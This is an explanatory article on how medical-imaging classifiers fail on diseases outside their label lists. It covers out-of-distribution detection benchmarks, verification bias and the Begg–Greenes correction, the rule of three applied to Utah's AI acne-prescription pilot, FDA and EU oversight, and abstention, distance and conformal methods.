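A classifier may easily reject a photograph of a cat and still fail on a new lung disease. Researchers therefore distinguish near unfamiliar cases, which look much like the training images, from distant ones, which are obviously different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines near cases as classes withheld from training but taken from the same image collection, and distant cases as images from other collections. Using the same collection keeps the equipment and image processing similar, so a good result on near cases is more likely to reflect differences in disease.

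*CLASP* (2026) uses a chest X-ray test that separates these differences. The familiar images are normal or show pneumonia. One unfamiliar set shows other chest findings, another comes from children, and a third consists of everyday photographs. A high average over the three would be weak evidence that a classifier can reject unlisted diseases, because the photographs are easy to reject.

*OpenMIBOOD* compared 24 methods of detecting unfamiliar images, all of which work on a finished classifier without retraining it. It used 14 datasets in three groups: microscope images of tumours, video frames from surgery and brain scans. The method with the best average, MDSEns, compares an image with the training data at every layer of the network. Its average AUC on near cases was 0.96, while using the classifier's top probability gave 0.53, barely better than guessing.

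The average for MDSEns is misleading. The table gives its results on four sets of microscope images.

| Difference from the training images | MDSEns, AUC | MDSEns, false alarms at 95% detection | Top probability, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cells with a different stain | 1.00 | 0% | 0.79 |
| New cancer, species, scanner and laboratory | 0.99 | 2% | 0.54 |
| New cancer only, first set | 0.72 | 84% | 0.60 |
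| New cancer only, second set | 0.74 | 87% | 0.54 |

When only the type of cancer changed (the last two rows), MDSEns had to flag at least 84% of the familiar images to catch 95% of the new ones, and no other method did better on either set. The researchers conclude that MDSEns mostly detects changes in equipment and staining, which affect the simple colours and edges that a network's early layers respond to. A patient with an unlisted disease is usually scanned on the same machine as everyone else, so these two rows are the closest match to that patient's case. The match is inexact because this classifier's task was to recognise dividing cells, not to name the cancer.

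The brain-scan classifier had no label for strokes. It gave stroke scans nearly the same probability of being "cognitively normal" as scans like those it was trained on, so its probabilities gave little warning. A method called ViM, which uses the network's features as well as its outputs, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.98. However, ViM may have detected differences in equipment instead of strokes, because the stroke scans came from other hospitals and ViM also scored 0.98 on scans that differed from the training data only in the scanner used. Testing ViM on scans of healthy people from the same hospitals as the stroke patients would help to settle this.

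The description of the second measure can also be confusing. The researchers define it as the error rate when the system correctly classifies 95% of the familiar data, which sounds like the reverse of false alarms at 95% detection. But the percentages for the microscope images all match whole numbers of images out of 251, the number of familiar test images (84.06%, for instance, is 211 of 251), so they must be false alarms on familiar images. Anyone comparing two studies needs to know which group the 95% refers to.

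### A challenge set of treatable look-alikes

A hospital can test a finished product with a challenge set, a collection of cases chosen because the product is likely to get them wrong. To test default labels, the set should include treatable diseases that are not on the product's list and could be mistaken for either good health or a harmless condition on the list. Free gas in the abdomen is an obvious choice for the four-finding chest X-ray system, as is optic atrophy, which the program in New Delhi missed, for eye screening software. Hospitals could decide which diseases to include first by using risk ratings like the dermatologists' ratings in the study by Roy and colleagues.

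The hospital should confirm each diagnosis with something other than the image under test, such as surgery, a biopsy or a CT scan. If it relied on the original X-ray reports, it would leave out the subtle cases that the radiologists missed. It should also include healthy patients and patients with listed diseases who are of similar ages and were imaged on the same scanners. Otherwise, a product could appear to detect a disease when it is only detecting a difference between scanners.

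The number of cases limits what the hospital can conclude. If a product gives none of 30 patients with a disease a reassuring label, it could still give one to as many as about 10% of all such patients, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With none of 300, the limit falls to about 1%. Few hospitals have 300 stored cases of a rare disease, so several would have to combine their archives. Demonstrating a failure takes far fewer cases. If 20 of the 30 patients receive "No finding", the hospital cannot rely on the label to rule out that disease.

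The hospital should report the reassuring share for each disease instead of an average across diseases. To estimate how many patients would be falsely reassured in a year, it would multiply each share by the number of patients expected to arrive with that disease that year. It cannot take those patient numbers from a challenge set, because the set's makers chose how many cases of each disease to include.

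## How can the failure be found among patients in care?

Stored cases can show that a classifier mislabels a disease, but not how many patients it mislabels in a year. To learn that, a hospital has to find out what was really wrong with the patients who got the default label, and it usually learns least about these patients. A positive result leads to a scan, a biopsy or a specialist who settles the diagnosis. A patient with "No finding" often goes home, and if the label was wrong, nobody records a mistake. The classifier then appears to miss less disease than it does, which is called verification bias.

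### How a sensitivity of 60% can look like 97%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the target condition. The classifier flags 60 of them, misses the other 40, and wrongly flags 100 patients who don't have the condition. The hospital gives the test that settles the diagnosis to every patient with a positive result but to only 5% of those with a negative one.

| Result | Patients | Tested | Ill, among those tested | Not ill, among those tested |
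|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flagged | 160 | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| "No finding" | 840 | 42 | 2 | 40 |

The hospital knows of 62 ill patients, and the classifier flagged 60 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 97%. The other 38 ill patients are recorded as healthy. If developers later retrain the classifier on those records, the training data will include 38 more sick people labelled "No finding". Sensitivity appears higher than it is, but specificity appears lower, at 29% (40 of 140) instead of 89% (800 of 900).

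The hospital can correct this with simple arithmetic. It tested one in 20 of the negatives, so each tested patient stands for 20. The two ill patients become 40, and sensitivity becomes 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. In general:

corrected sensitivity = flagged ill / (flagged ill + ill among tested negatives / share of negatives tested)

Statisticians call this the Begg–Greenes correction. The negative predictive value doesn't need it, because 40 of 42 is the same share as 800 of 840, about 95%. A hospital that only wants to know how often the default label is right can use the results of its checks without correcting them.

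All of this assumes that the tested negatives resemble the untested ones, but they usually don't, because doctors test the patients who worry them. Suppose 100 of the 840 patients still have symptoms and 20 of these are ill, while another 20 are ill among the remaining 740. Doctors test 30% of the first group and 5% of the second. They test 67 patients and find seven ill ones, six with symptoms and one without. If the hospital treats the 67 as a random sample, it estimates about 88 missed patients and a sensitivity of 41%. If it instead divides the number of ill patients found in each group by that group's testing rate, it gets 6 / 0.30 + 1 / 0.05 = 40 missed patients, which is correct. This works only if the hospital recorded the symptoms and tested some patients in both groups. If doctors had tested nobody without symptoms, no weighting could recover the 20 ill patients in that group.

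Chance can also distort the sensitivity estimate. Even if the hospital picks its 42 patients at random, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the sample includes none of the 40 ill patients, and sensitivity would then appear to be 100%. If the sample included four of them, sensitivity would appear to be 43%.

The test used to settle the diagnosis must also be able to detect the missed disease. Weighting the Lausanne eye-screening results could not reveal a missed glaucoma, because the specialists there graded only diabetic retinopathy. To find unlisted diseases, the hospital has to ask what, if anything, is wrong with the patient, not just whether they have the target condition.

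### Random checks and the rule of three

The most direct remedy is to have a computer pick some of the default-labelled patients at random, before anyone judges how ill they look. Each then gets the test that would settle the diagnosis or, for an image, a second reading by a specialist who has not seen the software's answer. A second reading is inexpensive and harmless, but it can find only what is visible in the image. A better test may carry risks, and few doctors would biopsy a harmless-looking mole on a randomly chosen patient. Some patients will decline to come back, and those who feel well probably decline more often, which brings back some of the selection bias.

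A hospital that finds no errors in its checks can't conclude that there are none. If the true share of wrong default labels is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. To rule out a rate of one error per thousand default labels with this confidence, it needs about 3,000 error-free checks. If it finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and it needs about 4,700 checks to rule out the same rate.

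A classifier can stay below such a limit and still miss every case of a rare disease. If one in 2,000 default-labelled patients has a perforated bowel, missing all of these cases adds only 0.5 errors per thousand patients. Checking 3,000 patients would find 1.5 of these cases on average, and about 22% of the time it would find none. For rare and dangerous diseases, it makes more sense to check a larger share of higher-risk patients, such as those in severe pain, and to weight the groups separately as above.

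### Following patients through registers

A hospital can also check its default-labelled patients against hospital and cancer registers after a set time and count those who have since received a serious diagnosis. Breast screening programmes do this for cancers that appear between a clear mammogram and the next invitation, and radiologists can then re-examine the earlier images to see whether the cancer was already visible. The Danish study of patients sent home with non-specific abdominal pain used national records in a similar way.

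This method covers every patient, needs no extra tests and is not limited to the diseases on the classifier's list. That makes it the best of these methods for finding an unlisted disease that nobody thought to look for, as long as the disease eventually leads the patient to see a doctor.

Follow-up time is hard to choose. A few days may be enough for appendicitis, but a slow cancer can take years to appear, and by then some patients will have developed new diseases that the classifier could not have detected. Registers also depend on somebody making the diagnosis. They are good for cancers and hospital admissions, but poor for eczema or early glaucoma. A patient who moves abroad, or who believes the reassuring result and ignores her symptoms, looks healthy in the data. The Navy's 12-week rule was a weak version of this method because it counted only patients who returned to the same hospital.

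### Running the software silently

Before using a classifier's results, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the classifier assesses every incoming patient but the staff don't see its answers. Doctors diagnose and treat as usual, and researchers later compare the doctors' diagnoses with the classifier's, as the Leeds team did in 1971. The trial also shows which patients arrive, including any the classifier wasn't built for, such as two-year-olds assessed by software for adults.

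Hiding the answers removes the main cause of verification bias, since the label can no longer influence who gets tested. Some bias remains because cases that are hard for the software are often hard for doctors too. In the earlier example, doctors working without the software might diagnose 57 of the 60 ill patients it would have flagged and 28 of the 40 it would have missed. Sensitivity would then appear to be 57 of 85, or 67%, which is above the true 60% but much closer to it than 97%.

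The hospital must decide in advance what to do if a hidden result points to an emergency that doctors have missed. A silent trial also cannot show how doctors will react to the labels, which matters because a false "Normal" often misled radiologists in experiments. Once doctors can see the results, the labels will influence testing again, so the random checks must continue.

### The Utah acne pilot

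In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its app, Nolla Derm, writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Oversight loosens after fixed numbers of patients, so the pilot is a useful case for applying the rule of three.

The app is for adults with mild to moderate acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app then produces an "acne severity score" and passes severe or complex cases to a doctor. A severity score measures how bad the acne is, on the assumption that the patient has acne. Unless the questionnaire or another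 part of the app identifies patients who have a different condition, "acne" could become the default label for any face with red bumps.

The table lists the stages that ABC News quotes from the company. The last column applies the rule of three, assuming the physicians find no misdiagnosed patients.

| Stage | Physician review | Upper limit on wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription in advance | 3% |
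| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| After that | A 10% sample of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 0.1%, after about 25,000 more prescriptions |

Even after 500 clean reviews, therefore, about one patient in 170 could still have a wrong diagnosis. Lowering that figure to one in a thousand would take 2,500 more clean reviews, or 25,000 more prescriptions at a sampling rate of 10%. The escalations and side effects are worth reviewing, but the company should keep them out of this calculation because they are not a random sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at about 500 patients on top of the first 100, which would lower the second limit only to 0.5%.

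To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The app could meet the agreement target while misdiagnosing a small group of patients. If 3% of patients had rosacea, another facial skin disease, and the app treated all of them for acne, agreement could still be 97% even if the physicians objected to every one of those prescriptions. The safety target could miss a slow-growing skin cancer, because the first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks, and such a cancer is unlikely to cause a recorded adverse event in 12 weeks.

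Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested the app on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. How useful that test is for finding missed disease depends on how many of those people had something other than acne.

### What the physicians could and could not find

Several conditions can pass for acne, at least for a while, and they differ in how much a reviewer could see.

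| Condition | Clues in the photographs or answers | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Rosacea | Redness and flushing, no blackheads | Usually an examination |
| Perioral dermatitis | Small bumps around the mouth, often after steroid creams | Examination and history |
| Yeast infection of the hair follicles | Itchy bumps of similar size, often on the forehead | A skin sample under the microscope |
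| Basal cell carcinoma | A single spot that does not heal | Biopsy |
| Polycystic ovary syndrome | Real acne, with irregular periods or extra facial hair | Blood tests, sometimes ultrasound |

The reviewers would probably catch many cases of rosacea and perioral dermatitis because the clues are fairly visible. The yeast infection is harder to catch, and missing it matters because it needs an antifungal drug. For polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, the label "acne" is correct but incomplete, like "reflux" in a patient who also has heart disease. A reviewer could suspect the syndrome only if the questionnaire had asked the right questions.

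If the reviewers see the same photographs and answers as the app, they may make the same mistake, which would then count as agreement. Nolla's reviewers should do better than the dermatologists in the 2019 skin image challenge because they have several photographs and a medical history, but such a review still measures agreement more than accuracy.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows how uncertain a physician's verdict can be. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, and that the figure rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed them. The second review therefore cleared about two thirds of the apparent errors. Doctronic's physicians also checked the patients whom the AI had referred to a doctor, and judged 69% of those referrals appropriate. Checking both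 renewals and referrals avoids the lopsided testing that causes verification bias. But these were the company's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the Doctronic pilot's plan for physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. Counting the early checks separately for each class prevents good results on a common drug from hiding bad ones on a rare drug. An acne pilot could likewise count results separately for patients over 40, for example, in whom rosacea and skin cancer are more common.

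Nolla can also find its mistakes during follow-up. Fadul told KSL that patients have weekly check-ins and that those who do not improve move to a clinician. This should catch many of the yeast infections. It is less reliable for rosacea, since azelaic acid treats both diseases and a patient could improve under the wrong label. It also misses anyone who gives up and cancels the subscription. Nolla could invite a random sample of patients, including those who cancelled, to an in-person examination after three months. A few hundred such visits would reveal more about wrong diagnoses than thousands more reviews of the same photographs.

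The state's contract leaves most of this to the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and requires an effective plan for known and potential risks. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, which gives it a financial reason to look for mistakes. The company's monthly reports to the office would not include a misdiagnosis that nobody notices. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that the reports include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed.

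The contract allows outside auditors to check individual cases, but only with de-identified data, which protects patients' privacy but prevents the auditors from looking up the same patients in a cancer register. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets Nolla share data with others if a patient explicitly consents, so the company could ask for this consent when people sign up.

### What US regulators ask

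The Utah contract is a local exception to licensing rules and doesn't change federal law. Most diagnostic software in American hospitals goes through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead. On January 7, the FDA (2026) cleared a diagnostic tool from Aidoc that looks for 11 findings on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis: appendicitis, diverticulitis, abscesses, blockages of the small and the large bowel, loss of blood supply to the bowel (or gas in its wall), obstructing kidney stones, injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney, and pelvic fractures.

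This list includes three of the six diseases that the Leeds program could name in 1971, but not the other three: an inflamed gallbladder, pancreatitis and a perforated ulcer. A patient with one of these gets no flag unless something else on the scan triggers one, although the hospital may run other software that covers the disease.

The statement of intended use limits the danger. The tool is for patients aged 18 and over, and it alerts specialists to scans that they should read soon. It does not diagnose or remove scans from the reading queue, and radiologists must still view the full images, so they also read the scans it doesn't flag. This makes monitoring unusually easy, because the hospital can find misses by comparing radiologists' reports with the software's output, without extra tests. If the hospital stopped reading unflagged scans, it would lose this safeguard and the data it needs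 to find misses.

Unflagged patients may wait longer for their scans to be read. According to the FDA record, the software does not lower any scan's priority, but a radiologist who opens the flagged scans first opens the others later. A patient with a perforated ulcer could wait behind several people with kidney stones.

Aidoc tested the tool on 1,769 scans from six American sites, with 280 scans for each finding, about half of them positive. For appendicitis, sensitivity was 97.9% and specificity 97.8%. Hospitals can choose among five settings. For obstructing kidney stones, the most sensitive setting missed 4% of cases and the most specific one missed 12%.

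The test scored each finding separately, so an unflagged scan that showed pancreatitis but no appendicitis would count as a correct negative for appendicitis. The public summary names the diseases among the negative scans only by broad category, such as "Inflammatory" and "Oncology", and gives no separate results for them. Federal rules for this type of program, as reprinted by Innolitics, require test data to include enough cases from important subgroups, including patients with associated diseases, to estimate performance in each. They also require the labelling to describe the intended patients and the situations in which the device may fail. The FDA may have seen more detail than the public summary contains, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool has only what the company and the agency publish.

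The rules are weaker for patients outside the intended use. The software accepts only scans whose technical data match preset criteria. A filter like this could keep out a child's scan, but not a scan of an adult with pancreatitis. Federal law also lets doctors use a cleared device for other purposes.

After clearance, the company must report adverse events and correct faults in its product, among other general duties. The FDA letter does not require a study of unflagged patients. A missed case of pancreatitis might never lead to a report, because the software worked as designed and the radiologist was responsible for reading the scan.

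### What the European Union asks

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, also requires manufacturers to state the intended purpose, the target patients and any conditions that rule out use. Once the product is on sale, the regulation requires more than the American clearance letter does. Manufacturers must actively collect performance data throughout the device's lifetime, from sources that can include registers. Their clinical follow-up must also look for systematic use outside the intended purpose, such as hospitals routinely running young children's X-rays through software approved only from the age of 14.

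How much this reveals depends on the method, which the regulation largely leaves to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that relies on complaints will hear mainly about false alarms, since a patient with a wrong "No finding" doesn't know there is anything to complain about. It would learn far more under the same legal duty by checking a random sample of negative results.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for hospitals as well as manufacturers. Hospitals that control the input to a high-risk system must make sure that the data suit its intended purpose, and they must monitor how the system works. Manufacturers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The data requirement would give a hospital a reason to keep a two-year-old's X-ray out of software meant for adults, but an adult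 with a disease the software doesn't list would pass the same check because that patient belongs to the intended population.

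## Can a classifier be made to say that it does not know?

Random checks and registers find wrong default labels after patients have received them. A classifier that abstained when a disease was not on its list would prevent some of these errors. The simplest method uses only the probabilities the classifier already computes. Other methods need its training data, examples of unlisted diseases, or a new group of patients with known diagnoses.

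### A confidence threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs one unit, deferring to a doctor costs *d*, and the classifier's top label has a probability of *p*. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so deferring is cheaper when:

*p* < 1 − *d*

Chow's rule is named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters. Under this rule, if a deferral is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should abstain whenever its top probability is below 80%. If deferrals are less bad than that, the threshold rises and coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, falls.

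The rule works only if *p* is the true chance that the label is right. The classifier gave the earlier patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, which is above the threshold, but her true probability was 36%, which would have sent her to a doctor.

Default labels can pass a confidence threshold just as easily. For the woman with the perforated bowel, each of the four detectors assigned a probability of about 95% to the absence of its own disease. All four were right, and an 80% threshold would not have withheld any of their results.

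A better rule would include *u*, the chance that the disease is unlisted. In Roy and colleagues' skin study, the penalty for a needless deferral is half that for a wrong label. If a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and *p* is the top label's probability assuming a listed condition, the expected penalty is 1 − *p*(1 − *u*) for answering and 0.5(1 − *u*) for deferring. With *p* at 90%, deferring has the lower expected penalty once *u* exceeds about 29%. It is difficult to estimate *u* or find a measurement that rises with it.

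### Rotating the image

One possible sign that a classifier does not know is that its result depends heavily on small changes to the image. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, rotated chest X-rays by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. They used a separate network to turn each version into a list of features, then calculated a score, without using any diagnoses, by adding up how far the features moved from those of the original.

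Researchers divided 42,918 test X-rays into four groups, from the most stable to the least, and tested three models on four findings. The share of disease the models detected was typically 25 to 30 percentage points lower in the least stable group. One model found 54% of collapsed lungs there, compared with 83% in the most stable group after an adjustment for how common the disease was. Yet its average confidence was 90% in the least stable group and 77% in the most stable, so a confidence threshold would have been a poor safeguard.

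Instability may not be the cause, however. Patients in the least stable group were 11 years younger on average, and the same model was better at ranking ill patients above healthy ones in that group. Good ranking with poor detection suggests that the whole group received lower scores, so a single threshold missed more of its disease. Adjusting for disease frequency could have done little to reduce the difference in detection rates, because the detection rate counts only ill patients. A lower threshold for this group might therefore work as well as deferral. All four findings were also on the models' lists, so the experiment does not show whether an unlisted disease would make an image unstable.

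### Distance from the training data

A distance method flags patients whose features are far from those of the training cases. It can measure the distance to the few nearest cases or to the average of each class. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient is from a class average and accounts for how much each class varies. If a feature averages 10 in pneumonia patients, a value of 14 is very unusual when most of these patients fall between 9 and 11, but ordinary when they range from 5 to 15.

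Measuring that variation takes a lot of data. Roy and colleagues used 512 features, which requires a 512 × 512 table of how the features vary together. Some of the skin conditions in their data had only about 80 training cases. The Mahalanobis distance separated rare conditions from common ones with an AUC of 0.68, worse than the 0.72 they got from the classifier's top probability alone.

Distance worked much better in a recent study of tumours. Hospitals use classifiers that read patterns of methylation (chemical marks on DNA), which differ between tumour types. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 65 classes of sarcoma (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and related samples, and another on 91 classes from a brain tumour collection. They then gave each network the other's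 collection as unfamiliar cases.

The best of the five detectors summarises each class by a single direction in feature space and flags any sample that lines up with none of them. For the sarcoma network, its AUC was 0.976, and when set to catch 95% of the brain tumours it wrongly flagged about 7% of the sarcomas. For the brain tumour network, its AUC was 0.957 and its false alarm rate was 13%. Measuring the distance to the five nearest training samples worked almost as well for the sarcoma network, with 8% false alarms, while the Mahalanobis distance produced 47%.

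Brain tumours are very different from sarcomas, but the two collections were also measured with different versions of the equipment. Some tumour types appeared in both collections, so the effect of the equipment can be partly checked. Of 98 samples in the brain tumour collection whose type the sarcoma network had learned, 72 got low unfamiliarity scores. The equipment therefore cannot explain the whole result, but it may explain some of it, because the other 26 did not score low.

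A smaller test, closer to hospital practice, used 33 clinical samples of tumours outside the training data, all of which the hospital's existing classifier had failed to identify correctly. Another classifier gave 14 of the 33 a confidence above 90%, the hospital's threshold for accepting a result. The direction-based detector separated the 33 from familiar sarcomas with an average AUC of 0.976. The samples it misclassified as familiar were closely related to tumours in the training data. Distance methods are most likely to miss tumours of this kind, and the error is serious if the related tumours need different treatment.

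Prototype methods also rely on comparison, matching an image against reference patterns that the network learns in training. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, found 486 studies of these methods in medical imaging. Of these, 234 were about classification, nine about detecting anomalies and three about open-set recognition, in which a classifier names the classes it knows and rejects anything else. Researchers in this area have evidently worked far more on naming the diseases a classifier is trained on than on noticing when a disease is not one of them.

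### Google's skin classifier and the "other" class

Developers can also train the classifier on examples of diseases it is not meant to name. The "None of the others" label achieved little in the 2019 skin challenge, where entrants had no official training images for it. Roy and colleagues at Google had 1,111 training cases of 68 rare conditions, from the same group of clinics as their 8,854 cases of 26 common ones.

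They first put all 68 rare conditions into a single "other" class, which raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.76. But such a class has no typical appearance, so they then gave each rare condition its own label, even those with only one or two cases. The software adds up the probabilities of these labels and uses the sum as the unfamiliarity score, without printing the labels themselves. A patient with a condition that was in neither group might get 3% on each of 20 rare labels, for a total of 60%, even though no single label looks likely.

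They also changed what training tries to minimise, which for each case became:

error = −log P(correct label) − λ × log P(correct group)

The group is either "common" or "rare", and λ sets the weight of the coarse, group-level term. Suppose an image shows a rare condition and the network gives that condition a probability of 20%. The fine-grained term is −log 0.2, or about 1.6, wherever the other 80% goes. The coarse term is zero if the 80% goes to other rare conditions, and about 1.6 if it goes to common ones. Training therefore rewards the network for recognising that a condition is rare even when it cannot tell which one it is. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022) reports that this worked better than deciding on the group first and the condition afterwards.

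They tested each version on the 65 rare conditions that they had withheld.

| Method | AUC | Common cases flagged when 95% of rare ones are caught | Common conditions named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, no rare conditions in training | 0.72 | 81% | 69% |
| One "other" class | 0.76 | 72% | 73% |
| 68 separate rare labels | 0.78 | 73% | 76% |
| Separate labels and the coarse term | 0.79 | 66% | 74% |
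| Five networks combined | 0.83 | 61% | 76% |

The figures with the coarse term are for λ = 0.1. At λ = 1, the AUC fell to 0.71 and the network classified only 51% of common conditions correctly. All five combined networks used the coarse term. Three were first trained on a huge collection of everyday photographs and two on unlabelled skin images, and the researchers think this variety helped.

Most of the improvements were small individually but substantial together, and they did not make the classifier worse at its main task. The AUC also rose with the number of rare conditions in training, from 0.731 with 17 to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Roy and colleagues suggest that still more conditions might help, and they may, but the last 17 added only 0.007.

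With the penalties described earlier, the total penalty was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of rare cases. That threshold would probably be too cautious in a clinic. Rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases but only about 20% of the original clinic data, and false alarms matter more when fewer cases are rare.

A chest X-ray developer could do something similar by asking radiologists to find the unlisted diseases among the "No finding" training images and giving each disease its own hidden label. Otherwise, a distance method would treat new patients with those diseases as familiar, because their images would be close to its training data.

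### Prediction sets

A classifier can list every label that remains plausible, instead of giving one answer or none. Conformal prediction selects the labels so that the list includes the true one with a chosen probability.

Suppose developers hold back 99 patients with known diagnoses and record the probability that the classifier gave each patient's true diagnosis. They sort these probabilities from highest to lowest, and the 95th is 12%. For each new patient, the software prints every label with a probability of at least 12%. The new patient is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that the printed list includes the true label is at least 95%. This holds however poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier will print longer lists.

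The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new patient could be swapped with any of the 99 without changing the odds. A different hospital or camera can break this assumption. An unlisted disease also breaks it, because no set of listed labels can contain the right answer. If the classifier gives a patient with an unlisted disease 90% for pneumonia and less than 12% for every other label, her set contains only pneumonia, which looks more certain than most correct results. If 2% of patients have unlisted diseases and the method covers 95% of the others, it covers about 93% of all patients.

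The guarantee is also an average over diseases. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) describes an earlier method whose sets contained the true label for 96% of the skin images it accepted, but for only 77% of those showing actinic keratosis, which can turn into cancer. In one confirmed case, the model ranked an ordinary mole as the most likely label, and the two-label set left out the true diagnosis.

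Their own method looks for labels that the sets omit too often and makes these easier to include. It also defers an image if its unfamiliarity score would be among the most extreme 5% when compared with the scores of held-back familiar images. They calibrated the method on one collection of skin images and tested it on two others, using four models trained on pictures and text.

| Test collection | True label in the set | Same, for the worst-covered condition | Average set | Deferred |
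|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 98.9% | 97.0% | 6.71 of 7 labels | 13% |
| PAD-UFES-20, clinical photographs | 99.9% | 98.9% | 4.99 of 5 labels | 32% |

The coverage is excellent because the sets contain almost every label. A program that output all five labels for every patient would score 100% on the second collection without using the images, much as "non-specific" on every form scored 83% for the naval corpsmen. Akhtar and Tanveer acknowledge this and treat the full sets as a sign that the models' features do not separate the diseases in these photographs.

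A full set is still safer than a wrong single label, because a doctor can see that it rules nothing out. But it indicates a difficult image, not specifically an unlisted disease, and the researchers measured coverage only for listed diseases. The deferrals were no more consistent. On the clinical photographs, 83% of cases were deferred with one model and 1% with another, though both models produced almost full sets for the rest.

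### What deferral costs

Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have an unlisted disease, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of everyone else. It catches 160 of the 200 and misses 40. It also defers 1,960 of the other 9,800, or about 12 for each patient it catches. In general, if *f* is the share of patients with an unlisted disease:

needless deferrals per catch = false alarm rate × (1 − *f*) / (detection rate × *f*)

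The table compares this detector with the best Google system, set to catch 95% of rare conditions.

| Detector and share of unlisted disease | Caught | Needlessly deferred | Needless deferrals per catch | All patients deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector, 2% | 160 | 1,960 | 12 | 21% |
| Example detector, 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 | 32% |
| Google system, 2% | 190 | 6,017 | 32 | 62% |
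| Google system, 20% | 1,900 | 4,912 | 2.6 | 68% |

Twelve needless deferrals per catch may be worth accepting. Deferring the same number of patients at random would catch only about 42 of the 200, with 49 needless deferrals for each. The detector also reduces the share with an unlisted disease among patients who still get an answer, from 2% to 0.5%. By the earlier rule for further tests, it is worth using if a missed disease is more than 12 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

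Some deferrals also help patients whose disease is on the classifier's list. The Google system named 76% of common conditions correctly, so many of the common cases it deferred would otherwise have received a wrong label. Counting all of these deferrals as needless overstates the downside of deferring.

How much work the detector adds also depends on what the hospital would have done without it. If radiologists read every X-ray anyway, a flag takes only a little of their attention. If the hospital bought the software so that nobody would need to read the normal X-rays, 2,120 extra readings could use up much of the saving. The hospital would then be tempted to raise the threshold, which would reduce correct flags as well as false alarms.

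### Why no method can guarantee detection

Better detectors would improve these figures, but there is a limit to how well any of them can be guaranteed to perform. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied methods trained only on familiar cases. They call detection learnable if, with enough training cases, a method's error approaches the lowest that its type of model could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar cases turn out to be. They proved that no method can meet this standard without assumptions about the unfamiliar cases.

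One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can look the same. Suppose a faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with an unlisted disease and 10% of everyone else. If 2% of 10,000 patients have the disease, the shadow appears in 180 of them and in 980 others, so a detector makes fewer errors by ignoring the shadow. If half of the patients have the disease, the shadow appears in 4,500 of them and in 500 others, so the detector should flag it. The training data contain nobody with the disease, so a million more such X-rays would not show which rule is right.

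*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar limits for AUC, even though AUC does not depend on how common the disease is. When unfamiliar cases overlap with familiar ones, the ranking that works best for one unlisted disease may not work best for another, and the training data do not show which of these diseases will appear.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a method can fail to detect unfamiliar cases even if none of them looks like a familiar one and the method can use as many training cases as it needs. For example, two hospitals might have identical training X-rays, none of which shows a thin crescent under the diaphragm. In one hospital the crescent is a harmless variation that happened not to appear in the sample, and in the other it is a sign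 of an unlisted disease. A method trained on these images must treat the crescent the same way in both hospitals, so it will be wrong in one of them.

They also found assumptions that make detection possible. One is that every unfamiliar case lies at least a known distance from every possible familiar case. A method can then accept any case within that distance of a training case and flag everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data cover more of the familiar region. Another is that familiar and unfamiliar cases do not overlap and that the frequency of either the familiar or the unfamiliar ones changes smoothly with appearance.

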